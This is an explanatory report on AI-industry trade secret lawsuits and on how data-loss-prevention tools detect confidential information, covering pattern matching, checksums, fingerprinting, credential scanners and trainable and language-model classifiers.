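Competition for AI engineers has led to a series of new lawsuits. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are using trade secret law partly because AI technology has relatively little other intellectual property protection.

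In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away xAI's employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in March she refused xAI a six-month pause to gather more facts and said it should have investigated before suing.

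The judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for good on June 15. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she held that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to reveal anything confidential about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she also distinguished asking a new hire to talk about past work from encouraging theft.

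The ruling was about what OpenAI did and knew. It did not establish that xAI's code was public or that nobody took it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the court never had to consider how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used a stolen secret.

Apple's suit against OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In its complaint of July 10, 2026, Apple alleged that two former employees now at OpenAI, chief hardware officer Tang Tan and technical employee Chang Liu, had taken proprietary information to help OpenAI develop devices, according to CBS News' *Apple sues OpenAI, accusing ChatGPT maker of stealing trade secrets*. In August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily bar OpenAI and the two men from using or disclosing the disputed information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI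 in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple also said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

By mid-October the judge had said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026), though this was a preliminary view and not a finding. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued, and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). A company can promise not to use something without conceding that it has it or that it is secret, so AppleInsider goes too far in treating the offer as close to an admission that OpenAI has the information. OpenAI has also accused a former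 employee of taking files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and has asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

Two smaller cases involve AI tools, and both are only allegations so far. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* describes a Colorado complaint by a firm that advises on pay, benefits and business risk. The firm says an employee recorded confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app before she left for a competitor. If so, some of the information may never have been in a company document. A scanner that checked the company's files and email could have missed it, and the company would have needed to notice the app instead.

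In the other case, the hospitality company Dorsia alleges that an engineer planned his move to a rival in conversations with Claude, on an account Dorsia paid for. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports Dorsia's claim that he ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information. If that is accurate, the chatbot could warn him because he had described his plans to it, and an outgoing file would not usually include such a description.

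### Leak detection logs as evidence

DLP logs can provide evidence on some of the questions in these cases, but not all. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, Google's DLP system logged certain transfers into and out of the company's network. Ding allegedly avoided immediate detection by copying material from Google's source files into Apple's Notes app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

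A log of this kind can show that a file moved, when, and to whose account. Prosecutors must separately prove that the file contained trade secrets. An alert that later appears in a successful case is therefore good evidence of a transfer, but it does not show that the software classified the contents correctly. The size of the upload or the use of a personal account may alone have triggered the alert.

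### Court records as training data

Misappropriation lawsuits would supply very few usable examples for a classifier, though their decisions could make good labels because judges and juries examine evidence from both sides. Quintara sued in 2020, and by 2025 its case had produced two descriptions of secrets that satisfied the trial judge, both in a sealed filing.

Sealing is a problem in almost any case about a live secret. In *InteliClear*, the judges deliberately described the database features only in general terms, so a reader of the opinion learns that a jury could find a trade secret but can't see the text the label would apply to. A researcher could collect information that became public during or after a lawsuit, but those examples would mostly be former secrets, from many companies other than the one that wants the classifier.

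The outcome of a case is also a poor label for whether information is secret. A researcher who marked the information in every case the plaintiff lost as "not secret" would include xAI's source code, though the judge dismissed that case because of what xAI had failed to allege about OpenAI. A win can mislead too, as in *Al Minor*, where the Supreme Court of Ohio called the client list a trade secret without considering Martin's argument that the information was available on the internet, because he had not raised it properly in his appeal. Settled cases may produce no decision about the information.

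Lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample of leaks. A company has to notice the loss, think it worth the legal costs, and have a defendant worth suing. Nearly all the disputes described here began when an employee left for a competitor or a business relationship ended. An employee who attaches the wrong spreadsheet to an email is much less likely to end up in a published opinion, but a leakage guardrail has to catch that kind of mistake most often. Companies don't sue over lunch menus and press releases, so the court records contain few of the ordinary documents that a classifier must learn to let through.

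Court rulings also come late. Martin resigned in 2003, and Ohio's highest court ruled on the case in 2008. By the time a court decides, a price list has expired and a product may be on sale.

The questions courts ask are more useful for training a classifier than the answers they reach. The order in *Quintara* could serve almost unchanged as a form for the people who label a company's documents: summarize the secret, explain why secrecy makes it valuable, record how the company protects it, and list its exact elements. Filling in the form for every file would take too long, but a company could do it for its most important secrets. "Customer pricing" would be too vague an entry, but "the $84 unit price for the 20-litre drum in our offer to Marlow Dairy, until we publish it or the offer expires" would be specific enough to use as a label and would show when to remove it.

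## Where does pattern matching work, and where does it fail?

A company that has described a secret exactly, such as "the $84 unit price for the 20-litre drum", still needs software to find it in outgoing messages. DLP products commonly start with pattern matching, which compares the characters in a message with a stored description or copy of the protected data, without interpreting what the message means.

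### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression describes a string of characters. In the usual notation, `\d` stands for any digit and `{6}` means six of them, so `\d{6}` finds a six-digit customer number such as 482913. But it also finds six digits inside a longer number, such as a phone number. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* recommends `\b\d{6}\b` instead, where each `\b` marks the edge of a word or number.

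Even a well-written regular expression matches any text in the right format. Cisco, which sells DLP software, warns that a rule for US Social Security numbers may also match a company's nine-digit account numbers.

A checksum can rule out most accidental matches for some kinds of number. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits. Software can check it with the Luhn test. The software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right. If doubling gives a two-digit result, it adds those two digits. The number passes if the sum of the doubled and unchanged digits is a multiple of ten. Here is the test on an invented eight-digit number, 7305 1849. Real card numbers are longer, but the steps are the same.

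| Digit | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 14 | | 0 | | 2 | | 8 | |
| Amount added | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The total is 40, so the number passes. If somebody mistypes the 8 as a 3, the total is 35 and the number fails.

For any set of leading digits, exactly one final digit passes the Luhn test, so about a tenth of random sixteen-digit order numbers will pass by chance. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule that also uses nearby text. A number of 14 to 19 digits that fits a card brand's pattern and passes the Luhn test counts as a low-confidence match. It becomes a high-confidence match if there is an expiry date or a keyword such as "cvv2" or "card holder" within 300 characters.

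### Keywords and known records

The keywords in Microsoft's rule also include "transaction" and "reference number", which appear in plenty of business email unrelated to cards. A shipping notice could therefore produce a high-confidence match if its tracking number fit a card brand's pattern and passed the Luhn test.

A company can also use a keyword list without a number pattern, for example to stop every message that contains the code name of an unannounced product. This works as long as people use the code name and the word has no other common use. Cisco gives the example of a hospital rule that stops messages containing "cancer" to protect patient records, but also stops a message about a cancer charity. An administrator can add the charity's name to a list of exceptions, but only after somebody notices the problem.

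Exact matching uses a table of the company's records. Marlow Dairy's supplier could upload its customers' account numbers and contact names, and the DLP system would store hashes of them. When an employee sends an email, a regular expression picks out any numbers formatted like account numbers. The software then hashes each one and looks it up in the table. If it finds 482913 there, it can check whether the contact name for that account appears nearby, which makes a real match more likely. The software doesn't flag an order number of the same length unless that number is also in the table.

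The first step has to be fairly selective. Microsoft warns that a loose starting pattern can produce so many candidates that the system times out and misses real matches. It advises against patterns such as plain numbers with fewer than five digits, because they are too common, so the $84 price would be a poor starting pattern.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting looks for passages from protected documents. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) describes the usual steps. The software splits each protected document into words, takes every overlapping sequence of, say, three words, and hashes each sequence. It may keep only some of the hashes to save space. When somebody sends a message, the software hashes it the same way and counts the hashes that the message shares with each protected document. If the count passes a threshold,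 the software raises an alarm.

Suppose a confidential memo contains the sentence "We will close the Leeds office in March." Its three-word sequences are "we will close", "will close the", "close the Leeds", "the Leeds office", "Leeds office in" and "office in March". A toy hash function could add up each letter's position in the alphabet (a is 1, z is 26), which turns "we will close" into 138. Real hash functions produce much longer codes, and two different passages almost never have the same one.

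| Text | Hashes of its three-word sequences | Shared with the memo |
|---|---|---|
| We will close the Leeds office in March. | 138, 143, 132, 122, 112, 110 | |
| Sadly, we will close the Leeds office in March. | 145, 138, 143, 132, 122, 112, 110 | 6 |
| The Leeds site shuts this spring. | 131, 185, 196, 226 | 0 |

The copy shares all six hashes with the memo even though somebody has added a word. The paraphrase reveals nearly the same information but shares none of them. Only identical hashes count as a match, so it doesn't matter that the paraphrase's first hash, 131, is close to the memo's 132.

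Microsoft offers fingerprinting mainly for standard forms. A company uploads a blank form, such as the one its engineers use to describe inventions, and the software looks for filled-in copies. An administrator sets how much of the form's text a document must contain to count as a match, from 30% to 90%, or requires an exact match. Microsoft's *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* notes that converting a file to PDF or adding a header can prevent an exact match. Lower thresholds allow for such changes but produce more false positives.

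A form's fingerprint identifies the kind of document, not what someone wrote in it. It would flag an invention form that describes nothing new and miss a valuable invention that an engineer explains in an ordinary email.

### Passwords and keys in source code

All these techniques work best on data with a fixed form. For example, card issuers design card numbers so that machines can check them, and people copy the numbers exactly because they don't work otherwise.

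Credentials, such as passwords and API keys, are a good test of how well pattern matching works in practice. An API key is a code that a program sends to an online service to prove that it is allowed access. Programmers sometimes leave credentials in source code by mistake, and many companies run scanners to find them. Researchers can usually tell whether a string is a real credential by reading the code around it, so they can measure how often the scanners are right.

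*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compares nine scanners on 818 public software projects. The benchmark contains 97,479 strings that looked like credentials, 15,084 of which were judged real by hand. GitHub's own scanner had the highest precision, with 75% of its alarms correct, but it found only 36% of the distinct credentials. Gitleaks, a free tool, found 88% with a precision of 46%. Five of the nine scanners had a precision below 7%.

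The results also varied by type of credential. Gitleaks found 99% of private encryption keys, which normally begin with a standard header line, but only 56% of authentication keys and tokens. It found 85% of passwords, which people can make up freely, but no other scanner found more than 57%. The benchmark contained only 60 distinct passwords.

Basak and colleagues traced many of the false positives to loose regular expressions. One treated anything ending in "key" or "token" as a credential, including the placeholder "testkey". Some scanners use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters in a string are, because real keys tend to look random. But "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scored 4.11, slightly higher than a random-looking code at 4.08. The scanners missed real credentials because of faulty expressions, file types they skipped, and services that had no rule.

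The benchmark probably overstates recall. Its creators found their candidates with 761 regular expressions, so it omits any credential that matched none of them. According to *AssetHarvester* (2024), they also used Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two of the tools that Basak and colleagues later tested. *AssetHarvester* describes a scanner that also traces how values move through a program, and this method found 86 credentials that were not in the benchmark.

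Newer studies confirm that pattern matching depends heavily on having the right rule. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested three scanners, one of them her own, on 400 artificial credentials of ten types. Each scanner found either every example of a type or none. Testing more examples of the same types would therefore reveal little, and Mishra concluded that ten types were too few to rank the scanners. False positives depended on the test material, and her own scanner raised the most on artificial text and the fewest on real code.

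*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) compared nine scanners on 194 real credentials in web applications. The best scanner that only read the code as written found 36.6% of them. The best that could also examine the running application found 77.8%. Twenty-seven credentials (13.9%) were not found by any scanner. The applications all belonged to one organization, and Gorijala developed one of the scanners.

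Scanners do better when they use patterns only to pick out candidates and then judge each candidate by the text around it. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, gave a language model each candidate from the same benchmark with about 200 characters of surrounding code. A model they trained for the task reached an F1 score of 0.985. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 when both are perfect.

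That test had equal numbers of real and false candidates, so a scanner that accepted every candidate would have had 50% precision. Real code contains far more false candidates than real ones. Rahman and colleagues gave a few examples to GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, and it had 93% precision and 95% recall on a sample with the same balance as the test. At the same error rates, it would have about 72% precision on the whole benchmark, where about 15% of the candidates are real.

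*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that marks personal data and credentials in any text without first searching with regular expressions. On another collection of source code, it had about 75% precision and 96.5% recall, counted by word fragment.

Credentials also leak through prompts to AI systems. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), researchers searched users' conversations with an AI model for strings that looked like API keys, then read 209 conversations by hand and found real credentials in 111. The count doesn't show how many credentials the search missed. Rules also need updating as new services appear. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on Android apps, in which a language model found new types of key, including OpenAI's, that scanners with fixed rules had missed.

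### Leaving ordinary passages out of the fingerprint

Most documents that a company wants to protect contain ordinary sentences as well as confidential ones. In 2013, Shapira and colleagues proposed a method meant to fingerprint only the confidential sentences and recognize them after light rewording.

The company supplies a set of confidential documents and a set of non-confidential ones. The software hashes the word sequences in both sets, then deletes from the confidential fingerprints every hash that also occurs in the non-confidential set. In one of the paper's examples, a confidential document reports that Barack Obama has invited Benjamin Netanyahu to the White House, and a non-confidential one reports an invitation to the Dalai Lama. The software drops the sequences about Obama issuing an invitation and about visiting the White House, and keeps those that mention Netanyahu.

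To cope with rewording, the method lets a sequence skip words and then sorts its words alphabetically, so that their order doesn't matter. It can also reduce words to their stems, so that "closing" matches "close". Suppose somebody rewrites the Leeds sentence as "In March we will be closing our Leeds office." The two versions share no three-word sequence. If the software may skip one word, it can skip "be" in the new version and find "we will close" in both. It can also skip "the" in one version and "our" in the other, and find "close Leeds office" in both.

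In the experiment on human rewording, paid workers paraphrased passages from old books. The software had to distinguish the paraphrases of 377 "confidential" passages from those of 2,659 others. Shapira and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that the software scores a random confidential passage higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary fingerprinting reached 0.923 at its best setting, and the new method reached 0.986.

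The best setting, which allowed up to six skipped words, stored about 46 times as many hashes as ordinary fingerprinting and checked text at an eighth of the speed. Allowing only one skipped word gave an AUC of 0.971 and took six or seven times the storage of ordinary fingerprinting. The extra storage matters most on laptops, which need their own copy of the fingerprints to check files offline.

The data were also stand-ins for real company secrets. Besides the book passages, Shapira and colleagues used Reuters news articles and treated those about international trade as confidential. They tried about 3,000 combinations of settings for each experiment and reported the most interesting ones, so a company that had to choose its settings in advance would probably get worse results. Removing boilerplate was one of the method's main purposes, but they left a direct test of this for later work.

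The filter also depends on how well the company sorted its documents. If somebody saved a copy of the Leeds memo among the ordinary files, the strictest setting deletes the whole memo from the fingerprints. A looser setting deletes a sequence only if it appears in several ordinary documents, which tolerates a few filing mistakes but lets more boilerplate through.

Hash matching handles a change of status more easily than a trained classifier does. When the company announces the closure, it can delete the memo's hashes without retraining anything, though somebody still has to record in the software that the announcement has happened.

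### Why pattern matching fails

Better rules would prevent some of the errors described so far, such as the match on "testkey". Other errors come from a mismatch between the words in a document and the information the company wants to protect.

Fingerprinting can miss confidential information that has been reworded. If a manager asks an AI assistant to summarize the Leeds memo for a supplier, the assistant might write "Leeds winds down before April", which shares no three-word sequence with the memo, even when the software is allowed to skip words. Summaries normally reword their source, so this can happen without anyone trying to hide anything. Fingerprinting is therefore a weaker check on AI assistants than on people who attach files. A trained classifier might recognize the subject, depending on the examples it has learned from.

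Boilerplate causes the opposite error. Shapira and colleagues give the example of an employee's confidential email about a pilot project, which ends with a signature block of phone numbers and addresses. If the software fingerprints the whole email, it may later stop an invitation to a poker game that ends with the same signature. Companies can list such passages as exceptions by hand, which takes a lot of work, or automatically filter out text that also appears in many ordinary documents.

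Confidential reports also contain public facts. A confidential report on a possible takeover might quote three sentences from the target company's annual report. If an analyst quotes the same sentences in a newsletter, the software finds a long exact match and raises an alarm, even though the sentences are public. Automatic filtering helps only if the annual report is in the set of non-confidential documents that the software checks against. No company can collect everything that is public, so some of these false positives will remain.

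Some secrets have no characteristic form. A furnace setting of 840 degrees may have taken years to find, but "840 degrees" looks like any other temperature, and a rule that blocked every temperature would block most of an engineering firm's email. Even credentials can have this problem. When de Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on invented examples, it found 71% of credentials right after a clue such as "my password is", but only 36% of those with no clue. Microsoft's guide to choosing a detection method recommends patterns for card numbers and fingerprints for forms. For project data, it recommends labeling files by where the company stores them, which avoids having to recognize the content.

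Messages that are harmless individually may reveal something confidential when read together. For example, one employee asks a removal firm for a quote in Leeds, another cancels the office's cleaning contract from April, and a third gives up its parking spaces. None of these messages mentions a closure, but somebody who saw all three could guess that the office is closing. As with the insurance quotes in *Compulife*, a program that checks each message separately would find nothing confidential.

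Software can look for combinations of details if somebody specifies them in advance. *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling* (Kaul, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that removes sensitive data from the files engineers use to investigate computer crashes. One of its rules can treat a ZIP code as sensitive only when a person's gender appears within a set distance of it in the same file. The Leeds messages would be much harder to catch, because the company would have to predict that a removal quote and a cleaning contract were worth connecting, and the software would have to retain the first message until it checked the second.

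## How well do classifiers trained on an organization's own documents perform?

A fingerprint of the Leeds memo can't match "Leeds winds down before April", but a trained classifier might recognize it. If the company had labelled earlier memos about closing offices, the classifier could have learned which words tend to appear in them and would not need a stored copy of the new text. The best argument for learning from examples is that companies write new confidential documents every day, while rules and fingerprints cover only what somebody has already described or stored. Writing rules also means showing sensitive material to the IT staff who maintain them.

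### Adding up words

*Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, 2011) reports some of the oldest and most encouraging results. The researchers developed a filter for outgoing messages at the security company Symantec and tested it on five collections of documents.

| Organization | Documents treated as private | Documents treated as public |
|---|---|---|
| DynCorp, a military contractor | 23 leaked documents | Its website |
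| Transcendental Meditation movement | 102 leaked documents from senior officials | Two of the movement's websites |
| Mormon church | A leaked handbook, cut into pieces | Its website |
| Enron | 399 emails | Its former website |
| Google | Blog posts about products | Public relations blog posts |

The best of the several kinds of classifier tested was a linear support vector machine that recorded which words a document contained but not their order. It gives each word in its vocabulary a weight and scores a document by adding the weights of the words it contains to a fixed starting value. A score above zero means "private". Training sets the weights and the starting value to separate the private examples from the public ones by as wide a margin as possible.

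Suppose Marlow Dairy's supplier trains such a program on its sales emails and its website. Training produces a starting value of 0.1 and weights that include 0.6 for "offer", 0.8 for "drum" and −0.9 for "careers". If no other words count, the email offering Marlow a drum scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.5, so the program classifies it as private. The careers page scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the program classifies it as public. But the program would also classify an encyclopedia article about percussion as private, because the word "drum" brings its score to 0.9. It would do the same with an article about volcanoes, which contains none of the three words and so keeps the starting value of 0.1.

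Hart and colleagues' first classifiers could give a lot of weight to common words such as "policy" and "procedure". Forty percent of the classifiers were biased towards labelling documents "private", which led to errors on documents with few familiar words. The classifiers also raised many false alarms on documents that had nothing to do with the organization.

In their solution, "supplement and adjust", the researchers first added 10,000 Wikipedia articles to the training set as non-private examples. They did not add the articles' new words to the vocabulary, so the articles only changed the weights of words the program already used. In the supplier's case, "drum" would lose weight because it also appears in articles about music. The extra examples made the program miss more private documents, so they then moved the dividing line back towards the non-private examples, stopping just short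 of the nearest one.

A second classifier corrected the remaining mistakes by labeling documents as private, public or unrelated to the organization. It used the first classifier's score, a similar score for public documents, and measures of how unfamiliar the document's vocabulary was. One such measure was the share of a document's rarer words that appeared in none of the private training documents. For DynCorp, this share averaged 54% in private documents and 96% in unrelated ones. For Enron, the averages were closer, at 83% and 99%.

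With both stages, the system flagged almost no unrelated documents. Across the five collections, it missed an average of 1.6% of private documents and flagged 0.46% of public ones. These are very good results for a program that only checks which words are present. However, false alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms in ordinary traffic, where leaks are rare.

### Secrecy, subject or genre?

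The program may not have learned to recognize confidentiality, because every private text in the Enron collection was an email and every public text came from a website. Emails have greetings, first names and informal requests, while corporate websites have marketing copy. A program could separate the two quite well without using anything that made an email confidential.

Hart and colleagues also treated all 399 emails as private, although other researchers had labelled them only as related to business. Most companies routinely send business email to outsiders. A message confirming a delivery date to a customer is not confidential, but it reads much more like the private examples than like a website or a Wikipedia article. The tests included no such messages as non-private examples, although a filter on outgoing mail would inspect them most often. A better test would have compared confidential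 emails with harmless ones by the same people.

The Google collection had no private documents, because Google had published every post in it. The classifier learned to tell product announcements from public relations posts, which differ in subject and style. The Mormon handbook was a real internal document, but pieces of one book share a vocabulary and layout, so recognizing one piece after training on others is fairly easy. DynCorp's documents were a more realistic test, but there were only 23 of them, so a single miss would have meant an error rate above 4%.

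Hart and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes responded more to a document's subject than to its secrecy, which was one reason they added the second stage. They also observed that confidential documents mention publicly known people, companies and places, and that the relationship between them is often what needs protection. A program that ignores word order has trouble detecting such relationships. "Acme will buy Birch" and "Birch will buy Acme" contain the same words, and a public report that the two companies had signed an ordinary supply contract would differ by only a few terms.

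No document in the five collections changed status during the experiment, so the classifier never had to recognize that a price list had become public or that an embargo had ended. The researchers expected the classifier to have trouble with the first documents of a new project, which may use words that appear nowhere in the training set. Those documents may also be the ones a company most wants to protect.

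A subject classifier can still be useful at a company where a document's subject predicts whether it is secret, as with the drawings of the new press.

### Official labels on leaked cables

The US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published offer a more realistic test, because officials labelled them as part of their jobs. In *Automated Big Text Security Classification*, Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues (2016) used cables from the embassies in Baghdad, London, Berlin and Damascus. They criticized earlier research, including that of Hart and colleagues, for creating "sensitive" documents from public sources. That criticism is fair for the Google blog posts but not for DynCorp's leaked files.

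The collection had about 74,000 paragraphs, each labelled unclassified, confidential or secret. One secret paragraph makes a whole cable secret, so a label for the whole cable doesn't show which paragraphs are secret. Labelling each paragraph avoids this problem, which also arises when a whole manual is labelled confidential.

The researchers grouped paragraphs with similar wording and trained a separate linear support vector machine for each group. A word that suggests secrecy in a paragraph about troop movements may not suggest it in one about trade, but a single classifier has to give the word the same weight in both. The separate classifiers did better than a single one on cables from all four embassies. But this first version had no separate set of paragraphs for choosing settings such as the number of groups, so its scores may be higher than they would be on new cables.

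*Automated U.S Diplomatic Cables Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with separate paragraphs for training, choosing settings and testing. Grouping still beat the standard classifiers, as well as a method that deleted training paragraphs on topics with mixed labels. F1, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5 for every label at every embassy, though not far above it in the weakest cases. That is well below what the error rates from 2011 would suggest, but the task was also harder. The program had to choose among three labels for short passages, and the same diplomats wrote both the secret and the unclassified paragraphs.

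Some of the cables were probably easy to classify for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Alzhrani and colleagues note that embassies used some unclassified cables as templates for daily reports. A classifier trained on a few of these reports can recognize others by their standard wording.

### Documents that contain their own label

A classifier can also get high scores by using text in the document that reveals its classification. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds of such markings in leaked cables: letters such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph, sentences stating the cable's classification, and standard notices restricting distribution. Earlier studies of the cables generally do not say whether they removed these markings.

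Zainab and colleagues trained a simple classifier that, like the one from 2011, adds up word weights. It was right 99.0% of the time on the original cables and 86.26% of the time on a set of 16,000 cables without the markings. The two sets may have differed in other ways, so the markings may not account for the whole drop. But the lower figure is a better guide to how a guardrail would perform, because a guardrail has to work when somebody retypes a paragraph without its "(S)".

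About 52% of the 16,000 cables were sensitive, so always answering "sensitive" would have been right about half the time. The simple classifier did much better than that, so the text does carry information about the officials' decisions. BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind current chatbots, did slightly better still, with 89.14% accuracy, but it missed about 13% of the sensitive cables, or roughly 1,100.

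Other shortcuts may contribute to the remaining 86% or 89%. Sensitive cables had a median length of 276 words, compared with 64 for the others. A classifier that used only length did much worse than the full models, so length can't explain all of their performance, but it could have contributed. The researchers also split the cables at random, which can put reports by the same embassy on the same events in both the training and test sets. The most heavily weighted terms included no confidentiality words, which the researchers cite as proof that the models must rely on content. This shows that the most obvious shortcut is gone, but the models could still recognize many cables by their standard report wording.

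For an IBM study, *A Text Mining Approach to Confidential Document Detection for Data Loss Prevention*, Park (2010) deliberately used confidentiality markings to find documents, collecting 957 that contained phrases such as "IBM Confidential" or "do not distribute", mostly from an internal wiki. The abstract describes more than 900 confidential documents, but the researchers found only 565 when they checked by hand. The rest used the phrases for other purposes, such as explaining when to mark something "IBM Confidential".

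Park's program used 13 clues to decide whether each phrase applied to the document it appeared in. The clues included capital letters, nearby negations, the phrase's position on the page and in its sentence, and the file's format and age. The program then combined these decisions by vote. Its accuracy was 86.4%, with 90.6% precision and 86% recall. A commercial classifier that used topic words was 77.78% accurate. A simple rule that looked for a marking in the first 15 sentences was 57.16% accurate, slightly worse than calling every document confidential.

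This is useful for a company whose employees mark their documents reliably. It avoids the false positives of a keyword rule and doesn't require information about why a document is secret. But Park tested only documents with a marking phrase, so the 86.4% doesn't measure how well the program handles unmarked documents, such as a strategy memo. Park proposed finding unmarked copies by comparing them with documents the program had already identified. That method has the same weaknesses as fingerprinting when somebody rewrites the text.

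### Training a commercial classifier

Companies have been able to buy trainable classifiers for about fifteen years. eWeek's *Symantec Touts DLP Machine Learning Technology* reported that Symantec planned to release one in the first half of 2011, and gave a software developer's proprietary code as an example of what it could protect. The classifier learned from sample documents that the customer had sorted into two sets. According to *Download VML profile feature set*, a support page from Broadcom, which now owns Symantec DLP, the trained profile consists of keywords from those documents.

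Vendors ask for surprisingly few examples. The table uses support documents from Broadcom, Forcepoint, Microsoft and Google.

| Product | Examples in the category | Examples outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec DLP | At least 50 documents; 250 recommended | At least 50 documents; 250 recommended |
| Forcepoint DLP | Typically 100–200 on one theme | A similar number or more, on related subjects if possible |
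| Microsoft Purview | 50–500 | 150–1,500 |
| Google Drive | At least 100 files for each label option | Files with the other labels serve this purpose |

The choice of examples matters more than these minimums. Forcepoint recommends using non-confidential examples that resemble the confidential ones, such as public patents if the confidential documents are draft patent applications. Telling these apart is much harder than telling private emails from websites, and more useful. But similar documents take a lot of work to find, so Forcepoint also accepts a large folder of the company's ordinary files, even if it contains a few confidential ones. A classifier trained on that folder may learn only to distinguish patent drafts from unrelated documents such as expense reports.

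Training fails if the positive and negative examples are too alike. Forcepoint's software then shows the error "Your positive and negative examples are too similar", which means it found no significant difference in the distribution of words. A company would get this error if it tried to train the software to distinguish unpublished price lists from the same lists after publication.

Forcepoint's guide suggests training several specific classifiers if one general classifier performs badly, which fits the results from the grouped embassy paragraphs. Forcepoint's *Knowing when to use machine learning* also tells customers to consider fingerprints or ready-made rules first. Its best use case for machine learning is separating a company's own source code from non-proprietary code, because developers change their code too often for fingerprints to stay current.

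Microsoft's software also depends on the customer's judgement. Microsoft asks customers for examples that are definitely in a category and others that are definitely not. Its *Create and retrain a trainable classifier* warns that the software treats every initial example as a strong one and cannot detect a weak or mistaken choice. This process encourages companies to leave out borderline files, which cause the most trouble in practice.

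Each customer has to find out for itself how well its classifier works. Google trains on 75% of the labelled files and tests on the other 25%. It reports the share of each label's test files that the model got right. It recommends waiting until every label scores at least 80%, though an administrator can switch on a label at 50%. A label with the minimum of 100 files is tested on 25, so a score of 80% means 20 correct answers, and the model's true rate for that label could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%.

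These scores measure recall, so a high score doesn't establish high precision, although a white paper by Google (2024) describes a score above 80% as a sign of that also. A model that labeled every file Confidential would score 100% for that label and 0% for Public, so an administrator needs to look at all the scores together. Google (2025) announced a redesign in July of that year, and the product now shows the scores alongside information about the training files and a history of earlier versions.

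The test files also come from the collection that the labellers put together. If they labelled 300 files from three old projects, a good score shows that the model can classify other files from those projects. A company could learn more by testing the model on labelled files from a project that began after the model was trained. In 2011, Hart and colleagues raised the same concern about new projects.

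### Keeping the model current

A trained classifier goes out of date as a company's business changes. Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* advises customers to review and retrain their models regularly. Google retrains its models every two weeks, and customers can't switch this off. It does this for data retention, because when a company deletes a training file, the model trained on it must be deleted too.

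Retraining alone does not correct a label that has become wrong. If somebody labelled Marlow's quotation Confidential in March and the supplier published the price in June, the quotation remains a Confidential training example, and the model relearns the outdated label every two weeks until a labeller changes it.

Google does not let ordinary users' corrections retrain the model. When a user changes a label that the software applied, the change affects that file and goes into a log. The white paper explains that the user may not understand the company's policy or may be changing the label to get around it. Only a small group of designated labellers can add training examples. This protects the model from bad corrections, but if a salesperson changes a label because a price is now public, the model won't learn from the correction unless a labeller takes it up.

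When someone edits a file, the software changes the label if the model's new answer is more restrictive. If the new answer is less restrictive, the old label stays unless a person changes it or the company replaces the model. This cautious rule is probably good for preventing leaks, but over time it leaves a company with more and more files whose labels are stricter than necessary.

### Language models as classifiers

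A large language model can classify documents without any training on the company's files. Google now offers this as a test feature. An administrator describes each label in ordinary language, including clues and exceptions, and Google's Gemini model applies the labels. When the policy changes, the administrator rewrites the instructions instead of collecting hundreds of new examples. The company could write "treat prices as confidential until we publish them", but a model given only the file would have no way to determine whether the prices had been published. Google warns that Gemini may give identical files different labels.

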